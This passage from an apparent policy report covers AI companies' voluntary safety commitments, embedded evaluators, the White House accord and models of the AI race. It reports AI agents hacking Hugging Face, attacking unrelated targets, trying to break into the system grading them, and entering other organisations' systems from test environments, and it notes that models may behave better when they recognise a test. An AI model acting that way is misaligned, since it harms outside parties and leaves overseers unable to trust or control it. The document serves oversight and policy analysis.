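| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | February 2026 | Yes | No | No |

The federal government has tried to override the state laws. A 2025 budget bill would have restricted state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order alone could not repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Federal safety rules were also slow to develop. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), still offered only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation".

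### Did Anthropic's example cause the rest?

Anthropic's public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and that the principles behind such policies helped inform the laws in California, New York and Europe. GovAI also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Anthropic has an interest in the claim, since the report measures the company's success partly by whether safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law".

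When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach that inspired it. ARC Evals had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023. That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, proposed using tests for dangerous capabilities to guide decisions about training and release. In July all three companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that its level 2 measures overlapped substantially with these promises.

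Legislators were also already considering AI safety rules. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of large general-purpose models identify and reduce foreseeable risks. On 13 September, six days before Anthropic published its policy, the California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, outlined a bill on the safety of frontier models.

Britain had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park that November. OpenAI announced its work on preparedness a few days before the summit. The summit could have prompted that announcement even if Anthropic had published nothing.

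The rivals' own statements are what Collier calls straws in the wind, evidence that bears on whether they copied Anthropic but doesn't settle it. In its reply to the British government, OpenAI said it preferred the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale. OpenAI therefore knew of the idea, but it could have learned of it from ARC Evals. Google DeepMind wrote that the wider conversation on "Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed its framework, but that was the British government's term.

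Amodei suggests that practices might also spread through hiring. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in it, "almost without fail". This is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers, and it would give rivals a reason to copy restraint, one that an aerosol maker's competitors lacked. But the account comes from Anthropic's own leader, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way.

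Anthropic probably influenced when OpenAI published its framework and how that framework was structured, with specific capabilities triggering specific safeguards. Its direct influence on later adopters is harder to see. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's, and the six companies that published in February 2025 were meeting a deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Anthropic may have helped to shape the Seoul commitments, but governments organised them and set the date.

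The evidence that voluntary practice influenced the law is better. In SB 53, California's legislature found that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. Legislators were relying on what companies already did, as one would expect from Lyon's argument about voluntary restraint and regulation. However, they credited the industry and did not single out Anthropic. If Anthropic had published nothing, its rivals would probably still have produced frameworks for the Bletchley or Seoul summits, perhaps some months later and in a less specific form.

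### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations included stronger protection against model theft by states, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment.

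The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty also made it harder to persuade rivals and governments to act.

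The second reason was that Anthropic saw little progress on safety at the federal level, though it had hoped governments would help once the dangers became clear. Finally, the company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND described protecting a model against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. A firm that gives up a profitable product faces the same free-rider problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, and it withdrew the promise before ever being forced to stop.

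Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions did contain an exception tied to rivals' conduct. But one critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of that piece that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had invited people to hold the company to it. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

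GovAI's analysts at first viewed the change rather negatively. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and might give rivals an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, which a published report is not. They added that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

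GovAI became more positive about the new policy after studying its details. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and it promised a public risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company. The old policy had also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it preferred an honest, weaker policy to a promise the company would not keep.

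SB 53 may also have made ambitious promises less attractive, because a company now risks a fine for breaking any promise it writes into its legal framework. Anthropic released version 3.0 less than two months after the law began requiring companies to comply with their frameworks. The timing does not show that the law caused the change, since Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and did not give the law as a reason.

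### The current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as the current policy on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer and keeps some commitments tied to what competitors do, but it makes no general promise to stop.

The policy's most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as at least a plausible cause. If improvements in computing power and methods normally multiply to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

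According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In August it had put the acceleration at less than double the normal rate, though METR calculated 1.97 times from the company's own figures.

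Under the original policy, Anthropic had to pause if it reached a new danger level without the required safeguards. The current policy instead commits it to security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports with outside review. Later that month, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

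## AI companies' unilateral moves of late 2026 and how rivals responded

In September 2026, less than seven months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, though no law required it to. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI made the same promise that day. The two companies have since kept their promises to different degrees.

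### Why assessors wanted to be inside

Outside assessors used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A dangerous model can do damage before release, while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would.

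In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system grading its work. According to Apollo Research, testing the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

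### Two promises in one day

Amodei published that essay on 12 September. He wanted companies to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Under his plan, every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require them of other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

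Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the pledge to 12 September and calls it a response to Anthropic's. Altman used the same phrase as Amodei on the same day, which is much closer imitation than anything DuPont's rivals did in 1988.

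But both companies were also under pressure from the same events. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so OpenAI would have had reason to offer reassurance even if Anthropic had said nothing. Earlier that week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that American politicians were discussing urgent regulation. Anthropic's example therefore explains the timing and form of OpenAI's promise better than it explains why OpenAI made one.

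The promise also changed less at Anthropic than it seemed to. Staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had been working there since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, gave it access to their most capable internal models.

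### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that companies building frontier models should have:

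1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

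The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, although its text says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

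The accord extended a weaker form of outside checks to companies that had not matched Anthropic's promise. Google, Meta and xAI could meet the third commitment by having an auditor assess their controls, without providing a desk in the building or access to internal tools. This was much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. OpenAI could use the lower standard too. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Similarly, retailers that had favoured the strictest timber label later accepted an easier one.

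An agreement that all the leading companies have signed could also reduce demand for a law, as such agreements did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. That would suit an administration that did not want a law.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

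METR published its main findings on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

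Readers could check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say which findings depended on that material.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

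Even so, METR's access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that the public could not have found. The public version put the acceleration at less than double. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below double, but Anthropic conceded that the true figure might be higher.

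The difference mattered because a doubling was Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Five days after this review, Anthropic announced to investors that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review hastened the decision, though Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

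### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrow subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help find faults in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
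| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and later its monitoring | First phase limited to one large training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

The clearest evidence that this falls short of Altman's promise comes from one of the assessors, Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about internal models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

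Contact with employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee would find it difficult to report a problem to Apollo discreetly. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

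OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

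The agreements make their own limits harder for OpenAI to hide. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

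Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Anthropic has come closer to meeting it on access. The two companies differ less on publication, because both can remove evidence before the public sees it.

### Stopped training and restricted internet access

OpenAI also took a step that Anthropic had not. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported the halt in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The halt lasted less than two weeks, so rivals had little time to gain from it, and it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a problem took months to solve. But it did briefly stop OpenAI's most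 valuable work, which letting assessors in does not do.

Anthropic announced its own restriction on 9 October, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. By the time of the accord, it had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

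Each company restricted access after its own models had misbehaved. Similar accidents explain the restrictions at least as well as imitation does, especially since OpenAI's restriction covers training and Anthropic's covers evaluations. Anthropic delayed training in late November, almost two months after OpenAI had resumed. This timing is weak evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI, because METR had in the meantime reported how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

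### The race to the top

Amodei expects good practice to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says a company can show that a responsible practice is possible and then let market forces press its rivals to match it. He says customers and the media sometimes press companies in the same way as the recruits described earlier. He thinks the leading company influences its rivals most, but acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

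The September promises fit this argument's claim about the media better than its claim about recruits. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within a day, before any candidate could have turned OpenAI down for lacking one. Publicity can prompt a response that quickly, but companies benefit more from publicity about an announcement than from publicity about the terms that follow. OpenAI published its terms two months later, and outsiders had to understand approved lists and redaction rights to see how those terms differed from the promise.

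Recruits may have more influence at that later stage, because AI researchers can judge such details. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. If candidates refuse jobs over these conditions, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to widen access. OpenAI's planned follow-up with Transluce will be an early test.

Amodei no longer relies on example alone. His November essay outlines a law with five elements:

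- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and audits.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable versions of itself. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Further rules would pace the development of frontier models generally.

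He opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and it is now asking for a law based on its example.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The political commentator Dave Karpf had made a similar criticism of the September plan, though he wants the government to be tougher on the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and, in Karpf's view, was winning the race.

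This charge is weak when applied to embedded evaluators. Hosting them takes some staff time and computing power and requires a company to give up some secrecy, and OpenAI has already agreed to host four groups. A law requiring companies to host them would therefore be unlikely to burden Anthropic's main rivals much more than Anthropic, although it would burden a small developer more heavily.

The charge is more plausible for speed limits. A company in the lead could benefit from a rule that slows everyone, because rivals would find it harder to catch up, as Reynolds feared with the tobacco law. But a limit triggered by a large jump in ability would bind the fastest company first. Whether Anthropic would gain depends on details an outline doesn't specify.

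### Who chooses the evaluators

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of large fines. He also expects the pay gap to undermine the evaluators, because someone who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement looks more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

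*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the most detailed case against METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving intended the RAND money for METR but admits having no proof.

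Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to oversee a company of thousands. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which may ease that problem. The funding would not address Gyges's last objection, that Anthropic can send the evaluators away at any time.

METR's November reports are some evidence that it would not simply approve whatever Anthropic did. METR disclosed the redactions and publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of a safety threshold. However, a finding that a company's research is accelerating is not bad news for its investors. A harder test of METR's independence would be a finding that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment or that a model was too dangerous to release.

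A law could answer much of this criticism if it had a public body choose and pay the evaluators and barred companies from dismissing them or withholding evidence from the government. Anthropic would then no longer control who examines it or what they can report. Its support for those terms would be much stronger evidence against the capture charge than its support for embedded evaluators in general.

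## Whether frontier AI meets the historical conditions

Frontier AI companies can restrain themselves by publishing information about risks, by adding safeguards to the models they release, or by slowing or stopping development. The table applies the seven conditions from the earlier cases to each, as of early December 2026. Ten cases are too few to prove any condition essential, but having a substitute and facing a threat of regulation fitted the results best. Companies don't need a substitute in order to publish, and some governments already require them to do so. A company that slows down has nothing comparable to sell and little reason yet to expect a law that would slow its rivals.

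| Condition | Publishing information | Safeguards on released models | Slowing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute to sell | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Dominant leader | No | No | No |
| Low cost to users | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Visible compliance | Partly | Mostly | Barely |
| Regulatory threat | Already law in places | Growing | Weak |
| Leader gains | Little | Yes | Unclear |
| Rivals in reach | Mostly | Partly | American ones only |

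### Safer models as substitutes

A company can add safeguards to a model and still sell it, and the safeguards need not make the model much worse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the kind of filter that Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse. With the filter, the model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and needed 23.7 percent more computing to answer. Few customers would notice the extra refusals, but the added computing would be a noticeable expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on it. These are a developer's own figures for one kind of safeguard, and good public evidence on lost sales is hard to find.

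Customers may not pay for all the safety they benefit from. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells its AI model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the developer may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. Customers have even less reason to pay to reduce risks that fall mostly on strangers, just as refrigerator makers had no reason to pay extra for CFC substitutes while CFCs were legal.

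A company that pauses development can keep selling its current model, but only until a rival offers a better one. The pause doesn't make the current model any safer for customers, because the danger comes from models that nobody has built yet.

### A short lead and customers who can leave

No company has a secure lead. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI. Eight days later Epoch reported that a new OpenAI model had roughly tied it. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and that the best American model with downloadable weights was about six months behind. The leading companies have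 stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead may be longer than these estimates.

SC Johnson and Volvo did not dominate their markets either, so a lack of dominance need not stop safeguards or published reports from spreading. It matters more for a slowdown. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If one company lost that much progress during Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, it would fall 2 to 3.5 points behind, less than the gain from one strong release. A year's pause would put it about 14 points behind, and more if AI is now speeding up research, as METR believes.

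Business customers can change models without replacing machinery, although they have to retest their software. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 percent of teams building on AI models had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Those suppliers kept releasing better models, so the survey is weak evidence of whether customers would stay with a supplier that stopped.

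Publishing reports places no burden on users. Safeguards mainly burden people such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions can resemble dangerous ones. A slowdown would delay better models, and any medical advances they might bring, for everyone. In the meantime, companies could use the computing they took away from research to serve customers, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

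### Counting tonnes and checking training runs

Governments could enforce the Montreal Protocol by counting the tonnes of CFCs that each country made, imported and exported. Measurements of the air provided a second check. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising even though countries reported almost no production, and other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

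A training run leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would have to watch the computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an agreement that would set a threshold for the amount of computing that makes a violation possible, list the types of chip that count, and require verification of how all computing above the threshold is used.

Power consumption can reveal a large cluster of chips, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it can't show whether the cluster is training AI or running climate simulations or financial models. The paper adds that no published study has measured how often this method would raise false alarms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. The device would help only with clusters that a country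 or company had declared, so hidden ones would have to be found another way.

A limit on the pace of research would be harder to check than a limit on training runs, because much of progress comes from smaller experiments and better methods. Inspectors would need to know how a company's staff use its unreleased models, something embedded evaluators can see.

Safeguards on a released model are easier to check, since outsiders can try to get around them. Anyone can see whether a company has published a risk report, but METR needed inside access to discover that the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates self-regulation as the weakest of four forms of AI governance, partly because several technical checks mean little unless a trusted outsider certifies them. That rating excludes schemes with independent auditors, so it criticizes companies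 checking themselves and supports the use of outside evaluators.

### Washington after the elections

The threat of federal regulation grew during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

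Senate negotiators went further and wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which cites Reuters. Their draft would also override state laws. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

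Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (the newsletter Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. In September he said that AI companies should police themselves.

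The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without Congress. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards accurately and keep the promises they advertise. Its authority to limit how fast a company develops AI is much less clear. The inquiry, like California's SB 53, may also make companies more careful about what they promise.

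### Who would lose from a rule

A law requiring strong safeguards would hurt developers of open-weight models most. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't screen what people ask it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access through their own systems and already screen requests, so a strict rule could remove some of their competitors while costing them little. This is the clearest opportunity in AI for a leader to raise rivals' costs. The rule could still be justified, because removable safeguards and unscreened requests also make open-weight models harder to control.

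Publishing costs the large developers about the same, so none gains much from a law that requires it.

A slowdown would hurt companies trying to catch up, and Nvidia, which sells them chips. But the leaders could lose heavily too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that commits the company for years and makes sense only if AI keeps improving and selling. DuPont, by comparison, earned very little of its revenue from CFCs.

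### China and the reach of a rule

An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and can require them to assess risks and protect users there. Neither law can stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

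The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the steps they have announced do not limit its development. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, although no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

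*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what a joint pause would require. In the model, the trailing country starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up because it would have less and less to copy. That gives the leader time to detect cheating and respond.

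But chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These results depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain. Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap, if it also holds for the two countries' unreleased models, would leave even less time than Gan assumes.

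### What models of the race assume

The simplest model of an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this model to competition between countries and assumes that each country values being ahead more than safety. That assumption leads almost directly to the conclusion that both sides race.

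Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, a disaster ends both companies' profits, whichever of them causes it. A disaster can happen only once the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, which improves at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

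In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on the hazard rate, which measures how dangerous racing is. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the cutoffs, restraint and constant racing are both stable. Each company would prefer that both slow down, but it won't slow down if it expects the other to race.

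Even high risk doesn't guarantee restraint in this model. If technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress early. For this to work, rivals must learn what the evaluators see. Anthropic's rivals could read METR's conclusions, but not most of its best evidence.

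Gan's model of companies gives less reason for optimism about a single leader. In it, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for research as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but gets all the benefit of finishing sooner.

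Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly risk. Companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered that total by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the reduction, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. It needs another 0.075 to make up for its lower chance of winning the market. Acting alone, it therefore needs a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times what the companies would require together.

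In the main example, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If one company adopts that pace alone, its rivals slow down too, cutting the share of their computing they use for research from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, a drop just over a quarter as large as under the common limit.

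More safety work helps less than it otherwise would, because it makes speed less dangerous and so encourages companies to race faster. If all three companies raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed.

The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. Gan also sets how much finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the market, so that companies in the model spend half their computing on research. The model leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way. The finding that a common limit reduces the chance of catastrophe is more believable than the size of the reduction, since it also holds when Gan starts from a 25 percent chance, which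 the limit lowers to 3.8 percent.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies race once their number passes a critical threshold, even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger in some circumstances, though they would also concentrate power over AI.

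### Ozone, nuclear power and AI

People have cited the ozone treaty as a model for AI since at least 2023, when *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* used the CFC phase-out as a precedent for an international body that would halt most advanced AI development elsewhere. The history is more encouraging than the paper's account of a switch from CFCs to HFCs, because most users found other ways to manage without CFCs.

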